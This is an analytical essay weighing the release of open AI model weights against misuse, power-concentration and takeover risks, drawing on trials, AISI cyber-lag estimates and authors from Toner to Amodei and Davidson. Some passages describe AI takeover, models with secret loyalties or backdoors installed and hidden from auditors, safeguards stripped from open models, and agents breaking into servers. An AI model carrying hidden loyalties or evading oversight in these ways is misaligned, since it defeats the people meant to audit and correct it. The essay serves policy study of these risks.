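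Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The main endpoint was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

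So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had designed it expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculated that, at the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all the tasks in a Bayesian model to get a more sensitive estimate. Success on a typical task was an estimated 1.42 times as likely with AI, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the result they had planned. Other results also suggested a benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet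 group. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step.

Results from written tests are more alarming. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in the laboratory, and according to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, AI models scored 45% on it while leading virologists scored 22% in their own specialities. Hong and colleagues suggest that a novice may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In their trial, the models frequently suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling techniques are easier to learn by watching someone.

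The trial does not show how much current models help. The newest models it included were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst-case risk from frontier models. They also tested only novices, so the result is weak evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same tools.

Open models trail closed ones by roughly three to nine months, so anyone could probably download a model as capable as those in the trial by about spring 2026. The result is most informative about open models from around then. It gives some reassurance about past releases but very little about the next ones.

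### What the cyber lag measures

In cybersecurity, the best evidence measures how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares them on two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. The other test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In AISI's internal tests, the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

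Open models were also cheaper to run. One attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which did less well, cost $1.19. Low prices help legitimate users, but they also let criminals afford many failed attempts.

The simulated networks in these tests had no staff or software defending them, so the tests do not show that attackers can now break into well-defended networks. AISI also cautions against drawing conclusions about other fields, so biosecurity researchers can't use the result to estimate how long they have.

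AISI also says its estimate cannot predict whether open models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had seen. British and American government testers later examined Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models on offensive tasks. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with those tasks.

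### The marginal-risk objection

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues objected that much of the research available in 2024 had not measured marginal risk, though they did not claim that open models were harmless. By their standard, an experiment like Esvelt's cannot show how much risk the model added, because it had no comparison group.

The novice trial has come closest to answering this question, and its result favours the critics. Access to the best models of mid-2025 did not produce a large, clear improvement among people who already had the internet. Some of Esvelt's later evidence also supports the critics, because the chatbots that gave him dangerous information (ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude) are all closed.

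An author worried about misuse can reply that the developer of a closed model can act when it discovers misuse. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a case in which Anthropic found that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Anthropic banned and reported accounts and strengthened its safeguards. It could have done none of this if those people had been running an open model on their own computers.

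OpenAI used marginal-risk reasoning before it released gpt-oss in 2025. According to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the company trained the model to perform malicious tasks, concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and went ahead with the release. They object that this standard is "a moving target". Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. Each new model also raises the baseline for judging the next, so small increases in risk can accumulate.

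A speaker in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks* said that for many risks "we're only as safe as the least safe model". This can support either side of the debate over release, because one more open model at an existing level of ability adds little danger, but the first developer to publish a model with a new dangerous ability makes that ability available to everyone. An author who fears misuse should therefore care most about releases that go beyond what existing open models can do.

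An assessment of marginal risk can give a different result as models improve. Bommasani also co-wrote Casper and colleagues' 2026 paper, which warns that open models could soon cross critical capability thresholds. This is consistent with his earlier position, because a new model might add much more to existing risk than an old one did.

The remaining dispute is partly about what to do while the evidence is missing. A company that withholds a model can publish the weights later if the model turns out to be harmless, but a company that releases one cannot undo the release if a new trial then finds a large effect. This favours waiting, though how long to wait depends on what the public loses in the meantime.

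Withholding weights could also hurt defenders. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in an open letter that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers that month, the safeguards on closed models misclassified the company's investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open models instead. The argument is weaker for biology, where defence is slower. Gopal and colleagues point out that the virus behind COVID-19 spread around the world within weeks, while countermeasures took more than a year to develop and distribute.

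### Preparing defences instead of restricting models

Toner accepts much more of the misuse argument. She agrees that advanced AI could make attacks much easier, that someone will attempt them, and that society isn't ready. But she rejects the conclusion that the only solution is to indefinitely keep dangerous models from spreading. She mainly criticizes a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep such models away from terrorists by tracking chips, securing weights and building in safeguards.

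Toner's reason is that matching a given level of ability gets much cheaper each year, even as the best model in the world gets more expensive to train. A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few enormous computing clusters. But to stop anyone from having a model that can help a novice make smallpox, it has to watch more and more people, because within a few years the same ability may run on a gaming computer. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to worry about the traces in ordinary soil.

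*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, Columbia University's free-speech centre, also uses the nuclear comparison. It accepts that AI creates misuse risks, but points out that nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Governments could enforce it only because the weapons depend on enriched uranium.

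Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a frontier model and its spread to models that anyone can obtain. She proposes using this time to prepare, and suggests that governments and companies could improve the security of power grids and hospitals, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and develop broad-spectrum medicines. She offers these as illustrations, since she is not a specialist in infrastructure security or biodefense. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case, arguing that controls on who can develop or use AI become less feasible as the number of developers grows.

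Someone who fears misuse could accept all of this and still oppose immediate release. The buffer exists because the developers of the most capable models keep them closed. If a leading company published its best model on the day it finished training, defenders would have no time to learn what it could do and prepare. Toner values the current delay of months or years before open models catch up, and she supports limited efforts to lengthen it. On the most capable new models, she is therefore closer to people who want to delay release than to people who want no restrictions.

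The length of the buffer is a more serious problem. AISI estimates that defenders have four to seven months in cybersecurity, but hospitals and utilities can take years to replace old systems. New vaccines and disease-monitoring networks are also slow to build. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short and that very fast progress could defeat her strategy. She still thinks effort put into it would do more good than trying to restrict access permanently. Guerra's strategy combines both approaches, with controls on information and materials, early detection, and a rapid response that traces the attacker.

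The value of a delay depends on how much harm it postpones. Ryan Greenblatt, who worries most about AI takeover, estimates in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* that open models able to help amateurs significantly would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. If he is right, even a six-month delay would save tens of thousands of lives, and more if defenders used the time well.

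Toner also gives a reason to be careful about inferring how someone divides AI risk from the arguments they make. In her experience, many people who publicly oppose the spread of AI because of terrorism are at least as worried about takeover. She suspects they emphasise terrorism because it sounds more respectable. If so, some authors who appear to oppose release because of misuse would still oppose it if that danger disappeared. She sets takeover aside in her essay, and is less hopeful that adaptation would work against it. She doesn't say how she would divide the total risk.

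A heavy weight on misuse can even favour release if the feared attacker is a government. A speaker in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* argues that states with biological weapons programmes will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, while open models would help others defend themselves. Guerra likewise thinks safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not slow a sophisticated state programme. Two authors who both assign most of the danger to misuse could therefore disagree about release because one fears terrorists and the other fears governments.

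## Why a heavy weight on power concentration counts for release

The hypothetical author B feared concentrated power most, and supported release on the assumption that it would make that danger a tenth less likely. Supporters of open weights expect some reduction because people who download a model own a copy that no company can withdraw, rivals can build on the model, outsiders can inspect it, and defenders can use the same AI as their attackers.

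A developer that releases one model's weights still has its data centres, its unreleased models and its head start on the next model. Release therefore prevents a monopoly only if these remaining advantages are not enough to create one.

### What release gives other people

People who fear monopolists welcome release because it can't be undone. The blogger Scott Alexander suggests in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, that if AI becomes central to the future, open weights could be "the difference between being free yeomen vs. corporate serfs".

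In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, gives an example of what customers of a closed model have to accept. Anthropic adopted a policy that could silently degrade some answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI system, and reversed it after researchers objected. Konwinski is troubled less by the decision than by Anthropic's assumption that it had the right to make it.

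Someone who runs a downloaded model doesn't have this problem, because the developer can't alter the copy. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) applies the same reasoning to privacy. A closed provider can promise to keep data confidential and the service available, but its customers have to trust that promise, while people who run the model themselves don't need it.

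This independence requires suitable hardware, and it doesn't last. A copy that is six months behind the best closed model at release will be eighteen months behind a year later. Users who want to stay close to the frontier need somebody to keep publishing new models. AI Frontiers concedes that only a few well-funded firms may be able to build them, and that those firms may share them only for a time.

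Released weights give rivals a starting point that would otherwise be very expensive. According to AI Frontiers, by August 2025 developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of models from the French company Mistral, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show lively competition to adapt models, but not to train the next frontier model, which Konwinski says costs billions of dollars. Alexander similarly writes that people with an open model can "use it but not improve upon it".

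In *The concentration of power in AI labs*, Doug Belshaw quotes an essay that distinguishes these two kinds of competition. If many organisations deploy AI, the developers have to satisfy all of them and can't just win over one regulator. But a handful of labs control the most powerful models, however many organisations use them.

People who fear concentrated power care about inspection because a model could secretly favour its maker. AI Frontiers wants auditors and regulators to be able to check that a model doesn't repeat foreign propaganda, suppress certain outputs or plant backdoors in the code it writes. If ministries and armies relied on a model with faults like these, its maker could gain power over them. Open weights make these checks easier, although a well-hidden backdoor might still go unnoticed. But outsiders can inspect only the published model, and a company that wanted to seize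 power could use one they had never seen.

The argument about defenders starts from the fact that some groups can get models despite restrictions on release. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, points out in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that they can train their own or obtain existing ones through blackmail, bribery or theft. He thinks these groups could become more powerful than any state if everyone else lacks such models.

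Release would remove that imbalance for the published model. This protects people only if the attacker has no better AI and defence works when both sides have the same one, which is more plausible for attacks on software than for biological viruses. Release therefore protects better against a gang with a stolen model than against the company that trained it, since the company may already have a stronger one.

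### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI's founders relied on the argument about defenders when they announced the organisation in December 2015. *Should AI Be Open?*, a post on Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, excerpts an interview that Elon Musk and Sam Altman gave to the journalist Steven Levy. Musk described a choice between many AIs and a small number, and said "probably many is good". He also wanted AI to be an extension of individual people's wills.

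Altman wanted AI to be "freely available to everyone" rather than a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. He said everyone, not just a company such as Google, would be able to use whatever OpenAI developed. He argued that OpenAI could put humanity's interests first because it had no shareholders to enrich.

Levy asked whether this would also empower a villain, whom he called Dr. Evil. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the few who aren't, and he expected many AIs to do the same. He thought the world would be much worse off if it had only one vastly superior AI and that AI went "off the rails" or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

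Altman thus considered a single dominant AI more dangerous than scattered misuse, which fits his support for openness. But the AI he feared might be controlled by a villain or by nobody, so we can't tell from the interview how he weighed concentrated power against misalignment. That matters because many AIs can contain a bad actor only if their owners can control them, and Alexander objected at the time that controlling a powerful AI might be very hard.

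OpenAI stopped sharing everything it developed. According to AI Frontiers, gpt-oss, released in August 2025, was the company's first open language model in half a decade. OpenAI approved the release partly because gpt-oss was less capable than its closed models, and it released GPT-5 two days later. Meta, which had long published its best models, delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep future "superintelligence" models private. In July 2026, OpenAI nevertheless signed the industry letter supporting open weights.

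Both companies cited safety, and both had commercial reasons to keep their best models. The technology had also developed differently from what people expected in 2015. Alexander recalls that he and other critics of OpenAI's plan imagined AI as a set of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had them compete at the frontier. Progress turned out to depend on enormous amounts of computing power.

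This made publishing a model less dangerous than those critics had feared, but also a weaker way to spread power than the founders had hoped. If a company and a university have identical weights but the company has a thousand times as many chips, the company can run about a thousand times as many copies of the model and train a successor that the university can't afford.

Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), which an AI safety researcher wrote after a conversation with Altman, compares this with the early history of computing. In the 1960s computers were large and expensive, and many people on the left regarded them as part of the military-industrial complex. Hobbyists who wanted ordinary people to have computers needed the machines to become small and cheap, and they did. AI systems, by contrast, are getting bigger and moving into ever larger data centres.

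The researcher worries that power could by default end up with a few organisations or with the AI itself, and lists America's weakness in open-weight models among the trends that make a decentralised future less likely. He thinks people can still choose a different outcome, because the cost of building AI doesn't determine who governs it.

### Pope and Belrose on controllable AI

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose also fear central control, but they start from the belief that AI will be easy to control. In 2023, Pope was a doctoral student at Oregon State University and Belrose worked at EleutherAI, which publishes open models. In their essay that year, "AI is easy to control", they put the risk of catastrophe at about 1%, according to Steven Byrnes's critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

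Belrose gives the reasoning in *AI pause will likely backfire*, which she wrote for a 2023 debate about pausing AI development. Nobody can directly edit the connections in a human brain, yet parents and schools bring up most people to be reasonably kind. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, and training adjusts those numbers towards whatever behaviour the developer rewards. Belrose thinks training would almost surely weaken a model's secret plan to kill people, because the plan wouldn't help the model earn approval.

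Byrnes objects that people can have secret desires for years without their brains erasing them, and that future AI may learn in a more brain-like way. He thinks a takeover would be likely even if control had an easy technical solution, because some people would still build AIs that pursue a goal relentlessly, perhaps for money, out of conviction or just to see what happened. He doesn't think anyone can reason carefully and put the risk as low as 1%.

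If Pope and Belrose are right to be optimistic about controlling AI, however, there is also reason to worry about who controls it. In his own contribution to the same debate, Pope wrote that rich and poor people currently have broadly similar intelligence, and that a ruler has only limited means of controlling other people. But AI, he argued, would let governments, corporations and wealthy individuals turn money directly into extremely loyal intelligence. A government could, for example, have AI read everyone's messages and decide whom to imprison. Pope thought this probably didn't require anything better than GPT-4. He also wrote that societies probably don't recover once centralisation passes a certain level.

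Pope believes AI will do what its owner wants, so he considers misalignment less likely and concentrated power more dangerous. The formula for judging release treats the two probabilities as separate inputs, but an author may derive both from one view about how controllable AI is. If Pope overestimates how controllable AI is, he has probably underestimated the risk of misalignment and may also have overestimated how firmly a dictator could hold power through AI.

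Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, a profile from February 2024, gives Pope's estimate of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%. He worried most about what people would do with AI and who would have access to it. He feared more effective censorship and a "values lock-in" that would halt social progress, and thought the public should be more concerned about over-centralisation. He ranked these dangers above AI doom but gave no probability for them.

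Pope's case for wide access rests largely on cost. Running an AI system costs far less than training it, so once a model has a skill, its developer can cheaply offer that skill to many more people. Powerful groups then gain less from controlling scarce experts. Pope considered this effect one of the most significant checks on centralisation, and thought that rules that created lasting inequalities in access to the best AI were among the riskiest. He wanted governments to prevent extreme, long-lasting gaps between the AI available to the public and that available to political elites, security services and the wealthy.

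Publishing weights would narrow those gaps, but cheap access through an API might too, and neither Pope nor Belrose asks developers in their essays to publish their models. Belrose opposes a pause partly because she thinks the global government needed to enforce one could become a permanent tyranny, which she counts as an existential risk. She also expects chips to keep improving during a pause, so one or a few AIs might suddenly gain immense power when it ended. Pope shared her fear of tyranny but thought a pause binding all the leading labs equally would reduce centralisation, because others could catch up.

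These essays explain why someone who fears central control would want wide access to AI. They don't state a position on open weights, so neither author is a documented example of someone who supports release for this reason, although EleutherAI's practice suggests that Belrose favours release.

A low estimate of misalignment risk makes it easier to argue for release. If B had put that risk at 1% instead of 2% and changed nothing else, release would have to raise it by more than a fifth, rather than more than a tenth, to change B's verdict. Someone with Pope's estimates therefore has less need to settle the difficult question of how release affects the chance of a takeover.

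### More cautious versions of the argument

Konwinski accepts much more of the case for restricting access than Howard does. He thinks advanced AI could enable cyberattacks, biological weapons and other dangers to civilisation, and he understands why people who fear these dangers want to centralise AI. But he considers distributing AI's power "just as important" as keeping it from bad actors. He objects to what he calls a "permissioned frontier", where a few companies decide who may work on the most advanced systems and what research they may do.

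He compares AI with the early internet, which telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to turn into a closed system. It stayed open because people such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed protocols that anyone could build on, and industries grew up that no single company had planned. The comparison supports his point about innovation better than his point about power, because anyone could set up a website cheaply, while only a few organisations can pay to train a frontier model.

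Konwinski also thinks secrecy is bad for safety. Medicine and aviation improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes, but the universities that produced much of the research behind modern AI now have hardly any access to the best systems built on it.

He nevertheless rejects "openness at all costs". He proposes a research commons where scientists could work at the frontier without joining a private lab. It would have public and philanthropic funding, frontier-scale computing power and access to the best models. He accepts that it couldn't match the largest labs' budgets, but hopes a smaller budget would push researchers towards methods the labs overlook.

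This makes his stance on weights hard to classify, because a commons could give thousands of researchers access to a model without letting everyone download it. His ranking is also incomplete, since he compares misuse with the distribution of power but doesn't say how likely he thinks misalignment is. Much of the concentration he describes is the milder kind, in which a few firms dominate an industry.

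Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, has the more extreme outcome in mind. In CoinGape's *Ethereum Founder Vitalik Buterin Advocates Open Source AI*, he calls open models on consumer hardware an important hedge against a future in which a few central servers control human thought. He suggests exempting small models that people can run at home from the rules for large ones. His support for openness may therefore weaken as models grow, even though the largest models would matter most to a would-be dictator.

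Buterin also takes the danger of widely available weapons seriously. According to CryptoNewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, his answer is to develop defensive technology that keeps pace with offence and is open to everyone. These remarks show what he favours, but not how he ranks concentrated power against misuse or takeover.

### Whether an older model restrains the leader

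Open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so the case for release depends on what the leader could do with that lead. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Buterin describes the worst case, in which a developer makes a sudden leap, perhaps through a better algorithm or a hundredfold increase in computing power, and uses it to find all the other possible improvements before anyone else. He doubts that the competitors would then "stay within sight of each other in the race".

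The speed of progress matters as much to a leader's advantage as the length of the lag. If some measure of AI ability doubles every *D* months, a leader has 2^(*L*/*D*) times the measured ability of a model *L* months behind. When the lag and the doubling time are both six months, the leader has twice the ability. If AI accelerates its own development and the doubling time falls to one month, the same lag gives the leader 64 times the ability.

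Belrose thinks gradual progress is the default, mainly because AI performance improves by smaller and smaller amounts as developers use more computing power for training. She wasn't writing about open weights, but her view supports the case for them, because an open model six months behind is a much better check on the leader if those six months bring only modest improvements.

The kind of takeover an author has in mind also affects the result. A company or government might become indispensable over many years, until nobody could afford to oppose it. Or it might use an unreleased model to seize control within weeks. Suppose release makes gradual dependence a fifth less likely and has no effect on a sudden seizure. If each accounts for half of B's 6% concentration risk, release removes

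3% × 0.2 = 0.6 percentage points,

which is the one-tenth reduction that B assumed. If gradual dependence accounts for only a quarter, or 1.5 points, release removes 0.3 points. That is less than the 0.4 points of misuse risk it adds, so B should oppose it. The verdict changes when gradual dependence makes up a third of the total.

An older open model is most useful for preventing gradual dependence on one provider. If a dominant provider raises its prices, monitors its customers or refuses to serve a political opponent, the people affected can switch to an open model that is only several months behind. Without open models, they would have to find another closed provider willing to take them. In a sudden seizure of power, they wouldn't have time to switch, and the dominant provider wouldn't need to keep their business.

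The best reply for release is that open models can help institutions resist the leader without defeating its AI, even in a crisis. A company or government that wants lasting control has to overcome courts, legislatures, armies, journalists and other companies. If these institutions use only the leader's AI, the leader can cut them off or interfere with the advice they get just when they need to resist. Having their own copies of an open model would let them keep working and check what the leader tells them. A six-month-old model might be good enough for that, and withholding it from the public would not take anything away from the leader.

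Several competing closed providers could offer some of the same protection, but they are few, and a government might be able to pressure all those within its borders at once. A downloaded copy would keep working as long as its owner had hardware and electricity. This argument for release is therefore most persuasive to someone who fears a gradual loss of independence and thinks existing institutions would resist if they could. It is much less persuasive if one lab's AI is expected to improve so fast that a model from six months earlier would be useless against it.

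Even the gradual version relies on developers continuing to publish good models. Buterin has more recently proposed that governments "mandate more diffusion" of technology, which would make sharing compulsory. Konwinski's commons would make researchers less dependent on the companies' goodwill. Both proposals would probably give governments more influence over frontier AI, which may not reassure someone who fears the state more than any company.

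## When fear of concentrated power does not favour release

B supported release because B estimated that it would make a lasting concentration of power a tenth less likely. That estimate makes sense if the fear is of a company, whose customers could switch to a downloaded model, but not if the fear is of a foreign army with its own AI, which loses nothing when a company elsewhere publishes a model.

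In B's case, release adds 0.4 percentage points of misuse risk and removes 0.6 points of concentration risk, so total risk falls by 0.2 points. If all of B's 6% concentration risk came from a government that release couldn't weaken, release would not reduce that risk, and total risk would rise by 0.4 points. If release also helped that government and made its dominance 5% more likely, total risk would rise by 0.7 points. B would then oppose release while still thinking concentrated power is three times as dangerous as misuse.

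### A dominant company

Releasing model weights is most useful against a company that gradually makes everyone dependent on it, which is close to what Konwinski fears, and much less useful against a sudden seizure of power. Even in the gradual case, a dominant company has little reason to publish the model that makes it dominant, so its customers need a rival to publish one.

### Amodei's position on authoritarian states

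Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fears governments more than companies. In a July 2026 statement responding to an industry letter that supported open weights, he described two "nightmare scenarios". Anthropic would benefit from limits on free competitors, but he wrote that the company had never advocated banning open weights.

He is mainly concerned that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress their own people. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, but not the only one. He groups misuse and misalignment together as a secondary concern. People might use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, and the models might have serious alignment problems.

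Amodei calls open release irrelevant to the primary concern. A government gains military power from a model by running it, whether or not anyone else has a copy. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army for drones and its security ministry for surveillance. Rules about publishing weights would not affect such a model.

Release does matter to his secondary concern, because safeguards can be removed from open models, their use can't be monitored, and their weights can't be recalled. But he sees no point in stopping American businesses from using Chinese open models, as US officials were reportedly considering, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to carry out an attack. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

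In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei gave a reason to doubt that a country that feared China could defend itself with a published model. He argued that defences against AI-run drones or cyberattacks would work only if the defender's AI was comparable to the attacker's in both intelligence and number. Publishing weights might help with intelligence, but the number of copies a country can run depends on its chips.

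The claim that release is irrelevant is more convincing for military superiority than for repression. No state can get ahead of the others with a model they can all download, but a government only has to be ahead of its citizens to repress them. In the same essay, Amodei warned that even if rival powers balanced one another, each could repress its own population, which would have no powerful AI of its own. A small dictatorship that can't train a frontier model could build a surveillance system on one it downloaded. Its citizens could download the model too, but the state would control the cameras, phone networks and data centres.

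The July statement also deals mainly with models from China. If an American company published its best model, the Chinese government would get that model without training or stealing it. Someone who shares Amodei's primary concern therefore has another reason to oppose releasing leading American models, although Amodei doesn't make this argument in the statement.

### Chips, distillation and testing

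Amodei proposes ending sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cracking down on smuggling. More capable models need more computing power to train, and China makes few advanced chips, so he thinks China can't overtake the United States without American chips. He also expects the controls to reduce his secondary concern a little, because developers beyond the reach of American law would train fewer dangerous models.

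Critics reply that the controls mainly speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. Amodei thinks China will build that industry anyway, but that doing so will take many years and powerful AI will very likely arrive first. The argument for controls is therefore stronger for someone who expects powerful AI soon.

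Amodei's second measure is action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Distillation takes much less computing power than training from scratch, so it partly defeats the chip controls. He thinks it can bring Chinese models within a few months of the American frontier but not past it. Many of the companies that distil models this way publish their weights, but he considers that far less important than the backing they get from an authoritarian state. Critics call distillation a legitimate and useful technique.

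The third measure would require all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to be tested for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei wants to use the tests to determine whether open models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He disagrees with the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely.

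For the tests to be effective, he says, China would have to take part. He thinks it might, because biological weapons threaten China too.

Amodei's stance on release is therefore conditional. The same test would probably restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model fails, its developer can add filters and monitor its users, but the developer of an open model has to make the weights themselves safe. Amodei considers training methods studied by Anthropic and the company AE Studio a promising way to do this. Mandatory testing might also let a government delay or block a model, which would worry anyone who fears that government.

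### The ranking in the January essay

Amodei says he has held these positions for many years, and his January essay supports this on the main point. He wrote there that people should worry about the use of AI to seize power, "likely substantially more so" than about its use by individuals and small groups to cause destruction. Seizing power requires overcoming everyone else, so he worries most about the strongest actors doing it. His concern about destruction is with the most numerous actors, because even weak ones can cause it on an enormous scale if attack is much easier than defence.

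That passage compares two kinds of misuse but doesn't rank misalignment. The July statement includes alignment problems in the secondary concern. Amodei is therefore a documented case, because he has given both his ranking of the risks and his stance on release in his own words. He fears concentrated power most, but his stance on release comes from his secondary concern, because he thinks release has no bearing on concentrated power.

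The January essay also lists more power-holders than the July statement. Amodei named four, in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, other non-democratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. Releasing model weights has some bearing on the last three.

He worries less about non-democratic countries that only host data centres, since they can run frontier AI but can't develop it. He still fears that such a government might seize a data centre and the AI running in it. If the weights were public, the government would need only the hardware.

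Release is more likely to help against AI companies. Amodei suggests they could use their products to brainwash their enormous user bases. A downloaded model would protect people from this, provided the company didn't build the manipulation into the weights. He instead proposes close public scrutiny and commitments by companies not to build military hardware privately or let individuals use large amounts of computing power without accountability. But he ranks companies last because they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. A reader who ranked them first would have a stronger reason to favour release.

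### One's own government

Amodei ranks democracies second because AI could remove the need for cooperation that now restrains them. He mainly fears that a handful of people could command an army of drones, leaving too few "fingers on the button".

He also says it would probably be constitutional for the US government to record conversations in public places on a huge scale and use AI to transcribe them and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support new civil-liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment, to prevent such abuses. But he wants democracies to have powerful AI, because he sees no other way to resist autocracies. The Decoder notes that some critics point to Anthropic's own $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

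Publishing weights could help a government that wanted to abuse AI. A company that supplies a closed model can forbid certain uses in its contract and build the restrictions into the system. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, recommends such terms partly because a government can't change them on its own. But a government that could download an equally good model wouldn't need the contract, because it could retrain the model to obey illegal orders and run it on its own machines.

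Published weights would also help courts, journalists and others who might resist the government. Whether this outweighs the help to the government depends on what access officials could get without release. If they can demand unrestricted access to closed models on national-security grounds, release helps their opponents much more than it helps them. If companies could and would refuse, release removes a useful restraint on the government.

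### A small group inside a laboratory

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider AI that surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. They identify three ways it would make a coup easier, even in an established democracy.

One danger is that a leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. The leader might need to automate only part of the army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. Releasing model weights does little to prevent this, because the danger comes from whose orders the army's systems follow. Release might even help a leader who couldn't otherwise get a capable model without restrictions.

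AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could replace the company's researchers with obedient AI and tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, and eventually the army could buy systems that would obey him when he chose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Davidson called this more technically plausible than an AI that develops a hidden agenda by accident, because someone would be working to install and hide the agenda.

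Auditors may not be able to find a secret loyalty from public weights alone. The report recommends that they also see the training data, and ideally the code and its history of changes, since installing a loyalty may require unusual techniques that are easier to spot there.

The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people have much better AI than everyone else. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a leader who secretly diverted 1% of a project's computing power might have the equivalent of a million capable people planning how to seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had the same capabilities, because others could keep the group in check.

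This part of the report is the most favourable to release, but it assumes everyone has the same AI. People inside a laboratory who were planning a coup could use a model the laboratory had not yet released.

### Sharing capabilities without publishing weights

The report proposes sharing capable systems among several independent groups as a remedy for exclusive access. It accepts that making every capability public would reduce this danger the most, but considers some capabilities too dangerous to make public, so it recommends different access for different capabilities.

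| Capability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military research and weapons | Few users, with oversight by several government bodies |
| Hacking and cyber defence | First those who secure critical systems, then more widely |
| AI research | Employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and general intellectual work | The public where possible, otherwise many trusted groups |

The report's main text takes no position on open weights. Its advice to make some capabilities public isn't support for release, because a company can offer them through an API. The advice is also easier to follow with a closed model. A single frontier model may be good at both political strategy and hacking, and a company that runs it can give everyone help with strategy while limiting help with hacking, whereas anyone who downloads the weights gets both capabilities.

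Davidson isn't a documented case either. The episode description for The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025) gives an estimated 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over 30 years, but the description isn't in his own words and doesn't compare coups with other AI risks.

The report nevertheless explains why someone could fear concentrated power and prefer a closed model. The danger of a coup may fall most when access expands from one group to several. Giving everyone else access might reduce it only a little more, while also giving the capability to terrorists and hostile states.

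Suppose that, for B, sharing among trusted groups removes 0.5 points of concentration risk and adds 0.04 points of misuse risk, while release removes 0.6 and adds 0.4. Sharing then lowers total risk by 0.46 points, compared with 0.2 for release. These figures are invented, but B would prefer sharing under any assumptions in which it loses little of the protection release gives against concentrated power and avoids most of the misuse.

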